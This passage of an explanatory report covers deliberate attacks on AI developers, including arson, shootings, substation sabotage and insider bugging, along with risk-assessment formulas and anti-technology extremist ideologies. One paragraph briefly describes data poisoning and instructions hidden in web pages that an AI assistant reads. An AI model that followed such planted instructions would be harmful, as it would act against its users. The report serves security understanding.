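# Violent extremism and other deliberate human attacks on AI systems: the threat and how developers plan for it

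## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and what makes it a threat?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots and driverless cars, depend on computers, buildings, stored files and the people who look after them. An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt by people to damage, disable, steal or corrupt any of these, or to hurt the staff. Some attackers are violent extremists, people who use or advocate violence for a political, religious or ideological cause. Others want money, a rival's secrets, or revenge for a lost job. Storms and software faults also bring AI systems down, but nobody intends them, and that difference affects how a developer can calculate the danger.

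### The five targets

Attackers can go after people, data centres and their supplies, model weights, training data and inputs, and machines in public places.

The people at risk range from chief executives to councillors who vote on building permits. In April 2026, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, found that most violent rhetoric in the American dispute over data centres threatens the buildings, but that local officials are often the target of vitriolic campaigns.

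Data centres house the computers on which companies train and run their models. They need electricity, cooling and contractors, and much of that is outside their perimeter. In June 2026 a 23-year-old man allegedly broke into a substation that supplies data centres in Mesa, Arizona, and tried to attach an explosive device to a circuit breaker. According to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026), he suffered burns and called the emergency number himself, and the explosion and fire caused $150,000 of damage. A grand jury has indicted him, and his trial is to begin in March 2027. KJZZ reported no motive.

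Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so an employee who carries the file out on a personal drive has taken the product itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways an attacker might try to steal the weights.

An attacker can also make a model behave wrongly without stealing its weights. In data poisoning, for example, someone might publish hundreds of web pages with false claims about a medicine, expecting a developer to collect them as training material. If the trained model then repeats the claims, the attacker has succeeded without accessing the developer's computers. An attacker could instead manipulate a finished model through its inputs, for instance by hiding an instruction in a web page that an AI assistant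 reads on a user's behalf.

Driverless taxis and delivery robots are the easiest of the five to reach, since they travel among the public without a guard. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

Attacks on AI systems are separate from the use of AI by attackers. A terrorist group that makes propaganda with an image generator is using AI as a tool, and most research on AI and terrorism is about such uses. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers lone-actor violence, digital propaganda and information warfare. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that this focus, though necessary, has overshadowed the question of what happens when AI is the target.

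### Protest, sabotage and violence

Most people who oppose AI never attack anything. They oppose it lawfully by signing petitions, marching, going to court and speaking at planning meetings. Some go further and commit civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and without violence to make a point, for example by blocking an office door until the police arrive. Sabotage is deliberately damaging or disabling property, and violence is injuring people or trying to.

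Putting a cone on the taxi is a borderline case. It does no damage, and the protesters wanted public attention, so it is closer to civil disobedience than to sabotage, though this is less clear if a passenger is stuck inside. Slashing the tyres would be sabotage.

An arrest or a radical opinion does not by itself make someone a threat. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described American residents arrested at public meetings and local officials receiving threats. Refusing to give up the microphone is quite different from threatening to shoot a councillor, even if the police remove both people. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, distinguishes groups by their methods. It treats the campaigns Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern. It also distinguishes Anti-Tech Revolution from violent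 extremism, because the group wants to dismantle the technological system altogether but by legal and non-violent means.

Security staff have a practical reason to distinguish violent extremists from peaceful opponents. The Counter Extremism Project warns that treating the wider opposition to AI as an extremist threat would put peaceful campaigners under suspicion and make the few people preparing violence harder to find.

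"Terrorism" is narrower than "attack". According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), CSIS reserves the term for violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider public. Someone who burns out a breaker in an empty substation without meaning to harm anyone falls outside that definition, but the data centre it supplies still loses power. A developer that planned only for terrorism would therefore leave out many attacks.

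### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

In everyday speech a threat is a menacing message or a dangerous person. Risk analysts use the word for a probability. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a study of how the US government should share out security money among cities, RAND defined three quantities for a given target, a given type of attack and a given period:

- Threat is the probability that someone attempts the attack.
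- Vulnerability is the probability that the attempt does damage, if someone makes it.
- Consequence is the expected size of the damage, if the attempt succeeds.

Risk is the product of the three:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US federal emergency agency, describes this product as a widely used approach. The result is an expected loss, which is the average loss over a very large number of identical years.

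A threat in RAND's sense requires both intent and capability. A resident who wants to black out a data centre but doesn't know how poses no threat to it, and neither does an electrical engineer who knows how but doesn't want to. Police and intelligence work lowers the threat, fences and alarms lower the vulnerability, and spare equipment and emergency plans lower the consequence.

A hypothetical developer faces two dangers. Vandals may break its office windows, or someone may blow up the substation that powers its main data centre.

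| | Broken office windows | Destroyed substation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (chance of an attempt in a year) | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| Vulnerability (chance that it succeeds) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Consequence (loss if it succeeds) | $50,000 | $100 million |
| Expected loss per year | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The expected losses are equal, but few planners would treat the two risks alike. Over ten years the developer can expect about four successful attacks on its windows, costing $200,000 in total, which it can budget for as repairs. At the substation it will almost certainly lose nothing over that period, but it has a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $100 million, which might bankrupt it. It could reasonably pay an insurer more than $20,000 a year to cover that risk. RAND cites the engineer Yacov Haimes for the point that expected values often misrepresent the risk of rare and extreme events.

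The two columns also differ in how reliable they are. The developer can check the figure of 0.8 against its own repair bills within a few years. No such record exists for the 0.002, and if the true figure is 0.02, the expected loss is $200,000. RAND warns that estimates for the extreme end depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions when there are so few past cases.

A planner who lacks a figure for the threat can use break-even analysis, which the US Department of Homeland Security, DHS (2010), describes in its lexicon of risk terms. The planner works out how likely an attack would have to be for a protective measure to save as much as it costs. Suppose a wall costing $50,000 a year would make the substation attack impossible. Without the wall, the expected annual loss is the threat multiplied by 0.1 and by $100 million, so the wall saves more than it costs if the threat exceeds 0.005, or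 one attempt in 200 years. The planner then has to defend only a judgement about whether the threat is above or below 0.005, rather than an exact figure.

Money also can't measure every consequence of an attack. If the attack on the substation could also kill a technician, someone has to decide how to weigh a death against a repair bill, and RAND says no formula can make that value judgement.

### Attackers respond to the defence

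The formula works best for hazards such as earthquakes, where the likelihood of an event does not depend on how well a site is protected. People consider defences when they choose targets, so the three terms are not independent for deliberate attacks. A measure that makes one site less vulnerable can raise the threat to another.

Security researchers call this displacement, and DHS calls it threat shifting. In DHS's example, only one of a row of government buildings gets barriers, so attackers pick another. They may also wait, bring more resources or change their method. Attacks on AI would probably shift outwards from the protected core. The Counter Extremism Project notes that a very large data centre may be well secured while its electricity supply, contractors and access routes are more exposed. Building the invented developer's wall might therefore send an attacker along the transmission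 line to an unguarded stretch, and part of the apparent saving would be lost. Some of it would usually remain, since DHS points out that a change of plan can take attackers time and money, expose them to detection or leave them with a less important target. In some cases, though, the change steers them to a target where an attack would do more harm.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that such weaknesses can undermine the formula as a guide to spending. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, developed this argument with small worked examples. In one, experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably would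 not work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, which makes the published ranking wrong.

Another of their cases needs no leaked document. An attacker can strike port A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or port B, with a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both ports partly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. Since B is the attacker's better bet, the obvious answer is to spend everything on B. But suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, and then he strikes B. Otherwise he turns to A. The two defences then save, on average:

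- B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives
- Both ports: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000 lives

The split defence is better because it allows for what the attacker may learn. If he could learn little, spending everything on B would be right. Brown and Cox therefore advise a defender who does not know what the attacker knows to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

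These cases are deliberately simple and assume a calculating attacker, but real attackers vary. Someone with a petrol bomb has probably not studied any risk assessment, though they can still notice visible defences such as a fence. An intelligence service may study a site for months. The better informed the attacker, the less a developer should trust a calculation that treats the three terms as separate.

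### The range of attackers

An aggrieved individual has a personal quarrel. The Counter Extremism Project gives the examples of a resident angered by a planning decision and a worker who believes automation destroyed his livelihood. Such a person usually has a particular target in mind and limited means. An ideological lone attacker also plans and acts without a group's orders or material help, but is motivated by a cause and so may travel to attack strangers. Small groups can pool money and skills and post a lookout, as Earth Liberation Front cells did when they set fires in the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, but each new member might talk to the police.

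An insider misuses authorised access, and so doesn't need to break in. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, had hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that staff found it plugged into a USB port. The engineer allegedly wanted to record conversations about the company's most advanced technology. This kind of knowledge is harder to protect than a file of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on.

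Criminal gangs seek money through theft or extortion. States have the greatest means, and some use them openly. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, causing temporary outages. Iran then warned that other American technology companies could be next. A former cybercrime prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that a data centre can do very little against a bomb from a fighter jet.

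The types overlap, since a state can recruit an insider and an insider can have a grievance. The list is useful to planners mainly because an attacker's type is a rough guide to its capability. The RAND study of model weights grades attackers by capability, from opportunistic criminals up to well-funded state operations. A developer has to decide how far up such a scale its protection should reach. Nuclear security planners record this choice as a "design basis threat".

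People often call attacks of this sort unpredictable, which can mean either that nobody can say who will act or that nobody can say what kinds of attack to expect. A developer who accepts that attackers can't be named in advance can still write down that someone may bring petrol to an executive's house, explosives to a substation or a recorder to a meeting, because people have allegedly done each of these already. RAND's measure of threat specifies a target, a method and a period but not who the attacker is, and RAND argues that what is threatened, and how, matters more for dividing up a security budget than by whom and why.

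The claim about kinds of attack is therefore partly true but too strong. A list drawn from past cases will miss whatever nobody has tried yet, and it does not show how often to expect each kind of attack. RAND considers threat probably the most uncertain of the three terms, because intelligence, history and expert opinion support only crude estimates. It advises planners to look for measures that would work reasonably well across many plausible futures, rather than rely entirely on a single best guess.

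## What attacks and threats have AI companies faced so far?

Known attacks on AI companies by people not acting for a state are few and recent. Most of the cases also remain allegations, because published accounts name no suspect or because no court has reached a verdict. Sometimes a group publishes a claim of responsibility, a statement that its members carried out an attack and why. Such a statement is useful evidence of motive, but a group can exaggerate its part or borrow someone else's fire. The main incidents since November 2025 are:

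| Date | Target | Reported damage | Claimed or alleged motive | Legal status as last reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Building site of an AI campus, Meudon, France | Arson, no figure given | Anarchist statement citing surveillance and war | Not stated |
| 6 April 2026 | Councillor's home, Indianapolis | 13 bullets hit the house | Note reading "No Data Centers" | Not stated |
| 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Small fire on a gate | Opposition to AI, according to prosecutors | Not-guilty plea to state charges, federal charges pending |
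| 12 April 2026 | Street outside Altman's home | None reported | None shown | Two arrests for negligent discharge of a gun |
| 15 April 2026 | Anthropic's lobby | None | Intruder said he was bringing a warning | No arrest |
| June 2026 | Substation, Mesa, Arizona | $150,000 | None reported | Indictment, trial due in March 2027 |
| July 2026 | Data-centre building site, Amsterdam | None, according to the developer | Climate protest | Developer plans legal action |
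| October 2026 | Executive conference room, OpenAI | No known loss of weights, code or customer data | Alleged attempt to record confidential talks | Arrest and federal charge |

### From Meudon to Indianapolis

In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre in Meudon, near Paris. The site belongs to Equinix, a data-centre company, and will supply the dense power and cooling that AI training needs. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, summarises the cell's statement. In it, the cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, alleging that it works with makers of AI-driven weapons and surveillance for use in Gaza and at borders. Lubrano gives no damage figure and mentions no arrest.

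In the same month, OpenAI reportedly locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat.

On 6 April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis city-county councillor who had supported a data-centre project, hitting it 13 times. According to the Counter Extremism Project, investigators reportedly found a note there reading "No Data Centers". Given the note, the shooting was probably connected to the planning dispute, but neither the Counter Extremism Project nor Lubrano names a suspect.

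The next day, attackers used incendiary devices at the construction site of a technology centre at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, and at electrical facilities around Bourges, France, that supply armament factories. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the links between technology, research and war. The table omits these attacks because neither target is an AI company, but Lubrano includes them in the same wave of anti-technology violence.

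### The attack of 10 April 2026

The case against the man accused of attacking Altman's home is the most fully documented. Most of the public detail comes from *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement. Such a statement only has to establish probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, and Villalobos notes that this one leaves out facts not needed for that purpose. It identifies the targets only as "Victim-1" and "Company-1", but *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI have both confirmed they were the targets.

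The accused is Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was 20 and lived in Spring, a suburb of Houston, Texas. According to Villalobos, he travelled to San Francisco and at about 3.37 a.m. threw a lit petrol bomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. The bomb set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he fled. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, roughly three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The police arrested him there and took incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document from him. Nobody reported an injury at either place, and cameras recorded both incidents.

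#### The document and the earlier messages

The document had three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", the writer gave his name as Daniel Moreno-Gama and said he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman. He wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example". He also listed the names and addresses of what appeared to be chief executives, board members and investors of AI companies. The second part discussed "our impending extinction" and the danger that AI supposedly poses to humanity. The third was a letter telling Altman that, if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

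The U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement of the charges, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), adds that the writer asked others to join his movement and that Moreno-Gama emailed a version of the document to representatives of his former college on the day of the attack. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* identifies the college as Lone Star College. The document probably matters more to the attempted murder charge than the damage does, because a scorched gate is weak evidence of intent to kill.

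Moreno-Gama had also written about AI online. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, said that he joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted about 34 messages. According to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), PauseAI said that he had no role in the organization and that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI has an obvious interest in distancing itself from him, but investigators can at least check the number of messages.

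Lubrano reports that Moreno-Gama had previously called more directly for violence, writing of "Luigi'ing" technology chief executives. The term refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Lubrano does not say where or when Moreno-Gama wrote this, so it is hard to judge how much warning it gave.

#### The charges and the plea

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to damage property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The federal law that Villalobos cites defines "firearm" to include destructive devices such as petrol bombs, so the second charge does not require a gun.

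California prosecutors brought eight further charges, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. They include attempted arson of an occupied building and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at his home. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life. Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges* reports that state prosecutors also claim the suspect travelled with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets.

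None of the charges in these reports is a terrorism offence. Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor for the district, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press left out that condition when it quoted him, which makes the matter sound more settled than it was.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). The two sides disagree mainly about his state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he had a history of autism and mental illness and had acted in an acute crisis. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into an attempted murder case to win a billionaire's support. Jenkins replied that she had seen no evidence of mental illness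 and that he had "sought diligently" to carry out what he believed was his mission. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco called the attack planned and targeted.

The court has heard little of the medical evidence. Ward said her client started seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026 and had received more than one diagnosis, while a prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, according to Courthouse News. A severely ill person can still book a hotel, compile a list of addresses and buy fuel, and the court will have to decide what the defendant intended.

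Investigators have also asked whether he had help. According to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), he checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April. On 8 April an unidentified young woman phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in northern California, for reasons the authorities have not given, and returned to the hotel the next day. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a firearm in a room registered to him. The police were considering whether the caller was a co-conspirator, but a request for a late checkout is weak evidence of a plot. If she knew nothing about the attack, he would still fit the description of a lone attacker.

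The most recent hearing on record was on 8 July 2026. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for the moment. She now described his condition at the time of the attack as acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. The federal charges were still pending, so no court had yet ruled on his guilt in either case.

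### Gunfire at the same address

At 1.40 a.m. on 12 April, two days after the fire, a Honda carrying two people stopped in front of Altman's property. According to the police report described by Thubron, the passenger put a hand out of the window and appeared to fire one round at the house before the car drove away. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco home*, however, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reports that the shot came from a moving vehicle. Nobody reported an injury.

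The police arrested two people, aged 25 and 23, on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, and seized three guns. Negligent discharge means firing a gun recklessly. It doesn't require intent to hit anyone and is a much less serious accusation than attempted murder. Neither account reports a link to AI, to Moreno-Gama or even to Altman's identity. The suspects may have had a motive that the police hadn't established, or they may have fired outside Altman's house by chance. On this evidence, the shooting should not count as an anti-AI attack, although its timing makes it easy to mistake for one.

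### The intruder and the threats at Anthropic

Five days after the fire, on 15 April, a man followed an employee of Anthropic, another leading AI developer, through a door that opens with a staff badge. He showed a guard an envelope marked with the name of a top executive and said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The Wall Street Journal, which saw police records, reported the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. An Anthropic spokesman said the company tells its security team to calm such situations rather than detain people.

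The man's words could have been a real warning, a disguised threat or a delusion. He got into the lobby by walking behind someone, and an armed man could have done the same.

Also in April, someone who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin the children of its employees, which he described as punishment for the theft of his work. The police classed the post as a terroristic threat but made no arrest, and the man said he had no desire to hurt anyone. In June, Anthropic reported an Oklahoma man who had been trying to get a refund. He wrote that because he could not reach a human being, he would come to the office with his pistol to talk about his money.

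None of these people seems to have been part of a political movement. The applicant had a personal grievance, the customer wanted his money back, and the man with the envelope presented himself as a helper. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records the *Journal* saw, but the number is not public.

Less famous companies also face hostility. Nico Laqua, chief executive of Corgi, an AI insurance company with about 200 employees, told the *Journal* that passers-by shout or curse outside its San Francisco café every day. Some complain that AI is raising their rents and taking their water. Someone also vandalised the company's free shuttle bus.

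### Incidents from June to October 2026

The June explosion at the Mesa substation caused the only reported injury among these cases, and the only damage whose cost was published. No motive has been reported, so it is uncertain whether the explosion was an attack on AI, since someone may want to damage a substation for other reasons.

In July, climate activists threw rubber balloons at the foundations of a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. The Dutch branch of Extinction Rebellion claimed the action and told reporters that the balloons contained hydrogen peroxide, acetic acid, table salt and acrylic paint. The activists wanted to make the concrete decay and its steel bars rust faster. They argued that data centres and AI worsen the climate crisis and help Israel, and they objected to job losses and the unpaid use of artists' work.

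Pure Data Centres, the British company building the site, said the action had not affected the work and that it would take legal steps against the participants. The company and the emergency services confirmed that balloons had landed but not what was in them, according to CNews' *Стройплощадку дата-центра Microsoft закидали «бомбочками» с кислотой, чтобы ускорить коррозию арматуры*, a Russian report based on coverage in *The Register*. *The Register* doubted that the mixture would work. Extinction Rebellion told a Dutch newspaper that it planned similar actions elsewhere. This was attempted sabotage under the distinctions drawn earlier, because the activists meant to damage the structure, even if they regarded themselves as non-violent.

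CNews also states as fact that opponents of data centres shot at the Indianapolis councillor's door to make him change his mind, but a note found at the scene can't establish who fired the shots or why.

The October case at OpenAI differs because the suspect already worked there. He joined in 2025, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he had no permission to enter the executive conference room where the recorder turned up, that cameras recorded him near it on several days, and that he went in on 5 October. *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (Geo News, 2026) adds that FBI officers found a second, similar recorder in a bag in the building, with his wallet and identity card. The contents of the hidden device were encrypted.

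OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover the conversations he was allegedly after. The summary of the charge in Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* doesn't mention a foreign government. If prosecutors later allege that he worked for one, the case would no longer belong in a list of attacks by people acting on their own.

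### Counting online threats

Digital threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing Liferaft, a company that searches social media and the dark web for threats to large corporations. The number then fell somewhat in June. Liferaft's chief executive said he was surprised by how bad things had become so quickly.

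The *Journal* did not give a starting number, so the sevenfold increase could be from 10 threats to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000, which would mean very different amounts of work for a security team. The period also includes the attack on Altman's home and the publicity that followed, so some of the growth may be a reaction to that one event. The fall in June is consistent with this explanation, but one month of data is too little to confirm it.

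Threats can also increase because people are posting more about data centres. According to the Counter Extremism Project, the Soufan Center found hundreds of online posts with threatening language about data centres but concluded that they were a small fraction of the wider discussion. Suppose that people wrote 10,000 posts about data centres in February and 70,000 in May, and that 1 per cent were threatening in both months. Threats would rise from 100 to 700 without the average writer becoming more hostile. To rule this out, an analyst would need the total number of posts as well as the number of threats.

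Liferaft sells monitoring, so it benefits when companies feel threatened. Its figure may still be right, but to check it, outsiders would need Liferaft's definition of a threat and its list of search terms.

The count also doesn't measure attacks, since many people who post threats never act on them. The job applicant and the angry customer both sent violent messages, but the *Journal* reports no attack by either. PauseAI says Moreno-Gama's forum messages contained no explicit call to violence, so a search for threats might have missed them. Liferaft's figure supports only the conclusion that security staff had many more hostile messages to read in the spring of 2026 than in the winter.

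### Frequency, skill and harm

From November 2025 to July 2026, there were five known physical attacks on homes, offices, building sites or power supplies connected with AI, in Meudon, Indianapolis, San Francisco, Mesa and Amsterdam. This count includes Mesa, although nobody has reported a motive for that attack. It leaves out the sabotage of Berlin's power cables in January 2026, for which an anarchist network gave AI's demand for electricity as one of its reasons.

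Five attacks in nine months are too few to predict the future rate reliably. If attacks occurred independently and at a steady rate, that count would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about two to 16 a year. That assumption is doubtful, because Lubrano expects that the attack on Altman could inspire imitators. Attacks would then come in clusters, and the uncertainty would be wider.

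The list is also probably incomplete. Lubrano points out that nobody keeps a comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism, and that existing databases often file such attacks under broad headings such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". Attacks on famous victims also get more press coverage. The fire at Altman's gate made international news, while the damage to Corgi's bus became public because its chief executive mentioned it to a reporter. The total of five should therefore be read as a minimum. It also can't show whether attacks are becoming more common, because there is no comparable count for earlier years.

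The attackers needed only petrol, a gun, a balloon or a chair, and several achieved little of what they apparently intended. But at least one appears to have prepared. If the prosecutors are right, Moreno-Gama crossed several states with a weapon and a list of addresses, and reached two targets before anyone stopped him.

Clumsy attacks are also the easiest to notice, so the record of known attacks is a fair guide to the skill of arsonists and shooters but a poor guide to the skill of thieves. Neighbours can see a fire, but a thief who copies model weights without setting off an alarm may never appear in any list. A better-hidden recorder at OpenAI might have gone undetected.

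The physical harm has been small, partly through luck. Accounts of these attacks report no deaths, and the damage with a known cost, at Mesa, is less than a large developer would spend on one senior engineer in a year. But thirteen bullets hit a councillor's house, and the petrol bomb landed on a gate rather than in a bedroom. Even if each attack on a home had a 50% chance of killing someone, there would be a 25% chance that two such attacks caused no deaths.

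Older attacks on people in other technical fields have been deadlier. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in his campaign against technology between 1978 and 1996. In 2011 an eco-extremist network killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico, and the next year anarchists wounded the head of a nuclear engineering group in Italy. Plots against data centres also predate the present AI boom. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, according to CNews. The past year's cases are too few for developers to treat the losses as the limit of what attackers can do.

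## Why do people attack AI, and do they form one movement?

The people behind the past year's attacks gave very different reasons, when they gave any. The anarchists at Meudon wrote about surveillance and war, the activists in Amsterdam talked about the climate, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home wrote about human extinction. Researchers sort such people into strands by what they believe technology is and what they want in its place.

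Some extremists mainly want to destroy technology, whether all of industry or only AI. Others have a different main goal, such as a white homeland or the end of capitalism, and hostility to technology is one theme among several. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, draws this distinction in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026). It matters to a developer because an attacker who wants to stop AI has a reason to target AI companies repeatedly, while a neo-Nazi who wants to cause blackouts may be just as satisfied with attacking a substation that supplies a hospital.

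### What AI means to each strand

The modern strands have two well-known forerunners. The Luddites, skilled English textile workers, began breaking particular machines in 1811 because those machines threatened their livelihoods. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, condemned industrial technology as a whole. According to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, a history on an American homeland-security site, he argued in his 1995 manifesto that technology is a self-perpetuating system that traps even the people nominally in charge, and that humans are biologically unable to adapt to it. If so, no law could repair the system, and Kaczynski concluded that revolutionaries had to destroy it.

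**Insurrectionary anarchists** reject all hierarchy and favour illegal action by small, leaderless cells. In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) writes that they see technology as the means by which a "techno-elite" is building a "prison-society". To them AI stands for surveillance, policing and automated war. They therefore attack technology companies and research centres, and also the power lines and railways that serve them. In 2022, saboteurs in Grenoble cut off electricity to thousands of people to hit two microelectronics and semiconductor companies, Lubrano reports. These anarchists mostly avoid killing but sometimes attack people, as when they wounded the Italian nuclear executive.

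**Radical environmentalists** believe that all living things have value and that people should interfere with nature only as much as they need to survive. They oppose technology mainly because of the ecological damage it does. AI concerns them because it uses a lot of land, water and electricity, so the obvious targets are data centres and their power supply. According to HSToday, the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front carried out more than 189 arson and vandalism attacks over three decades without killing anyone.

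A later offshoot, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, has dropped this restraint. The network, which killed the nanotechnology scientist in Mexico, regards nature and technology as enemies in a cosmic war. Its members consider ordinary city-dwellers part of the technological system, so they see shopping centres and universities, as well as laboratories, as legitimate targets. The network has claimed 48 attacks, but Lubrano says its activity has declined in recent years.

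**Eco-fascists** believe that a race and its land belong together, and that technology weakens the bond. AI is only a small part of this worldview. They mainly target people they regard as racial enemies, with power and communications equipment a secondary target. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 called himself an eco-fascist.

**Neo-Nazi accelerationists** want to hasten the collapse of society so that a racial order can replace it. They might attack a data centre or a substation for the disruption its loss would cause, even if they don't care about AI. Researchers disagree about whether they are a separate strand. HSToday discusses them under eco-fascism, while Lubrano treats accelerationism as a strategy that anarchists and eco-extremists also use. Planners have a reason to list them separately, because these attackers may choose a site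 by the size of the blackout it would cause and never mention AI.

**People who fear human extinction** believe that a future AI system could kill everyone. They may have no objection to railways, factories or ordinary software. They direct their anger at the few companies building the most advanced systems, and so at those companies' executives, researchers, investors and computing sites. Daniel Moreno-Gama is the clearest alleged case. According to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), his online record suggests that he moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of AI as an existential threat, and finally to endorsing martyrdom for the cause.

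### Lubrano's account: a shared set of beliefs

Mauro Lubrano argues that much of this violence belongs to a single ideological current, which he calls anti-technology extremism. He begins with three fears that have recurred in opposition to technology since the Industrial Revolution. People fear for their livelihoods (the material threat), their connection to nature and each other (the ontological threat), and the survival of humanity (the existential threat).

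Most people with such fears want better rules or simply put up with the technology. Extremism, in Lubrano's account, grows out of the existential fear, among those who have given up on reform. He identifies four elements in their thinking:

1. Technology is a "megamachine", a single system that includes the people who work in it. Repairing one part would leave the rest intact, so the whole has to go.
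2. There is something natural or human to preserve. For anarchists this is freedom, for eco-extremists wild nature, and for eco-fascists an idealised racial past.
3. A catastrophe that will sweep away the present order is close or has already begun, which makes action urgent.
4. The struggle needs no leaders and should speed up the collapse. Individuals and small cells can therefore act without waiting for orders.

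The second element varies so much that Lubrano calls anti-technology extremism a flexible current rather than a unified movement. He also uses the framework to explain why attackers target both people and infrastructure. They attack a prominent person to set an example for others, an old anarchist idea known as propaganda of the deed, and they attack infrastructure to make the system fail.

This account fits the European arsonists well, since they published statements that blame technology for surveillance, war and damage to the planet. The American cases fit less well. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about an approaching catastrophe and seems to have acted without a leader, but the published parts of his document do not condemn technology as a whole. The note in Indianapolis read only "No Data Centers", which is too little to infer a worldview from. Lubrano accepts that both attacks may have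 come from people without ties to any ideology or network. He still counts them as anti-technology terrorism, which goes beyond his own definition.

He describes anti-technology extremists as a fringe that is unlikely to threaten society's existence, and he considers proportionate police and intelligence work sufficient for now.

### Veilleux-Lepage's account: conditions that produce anger

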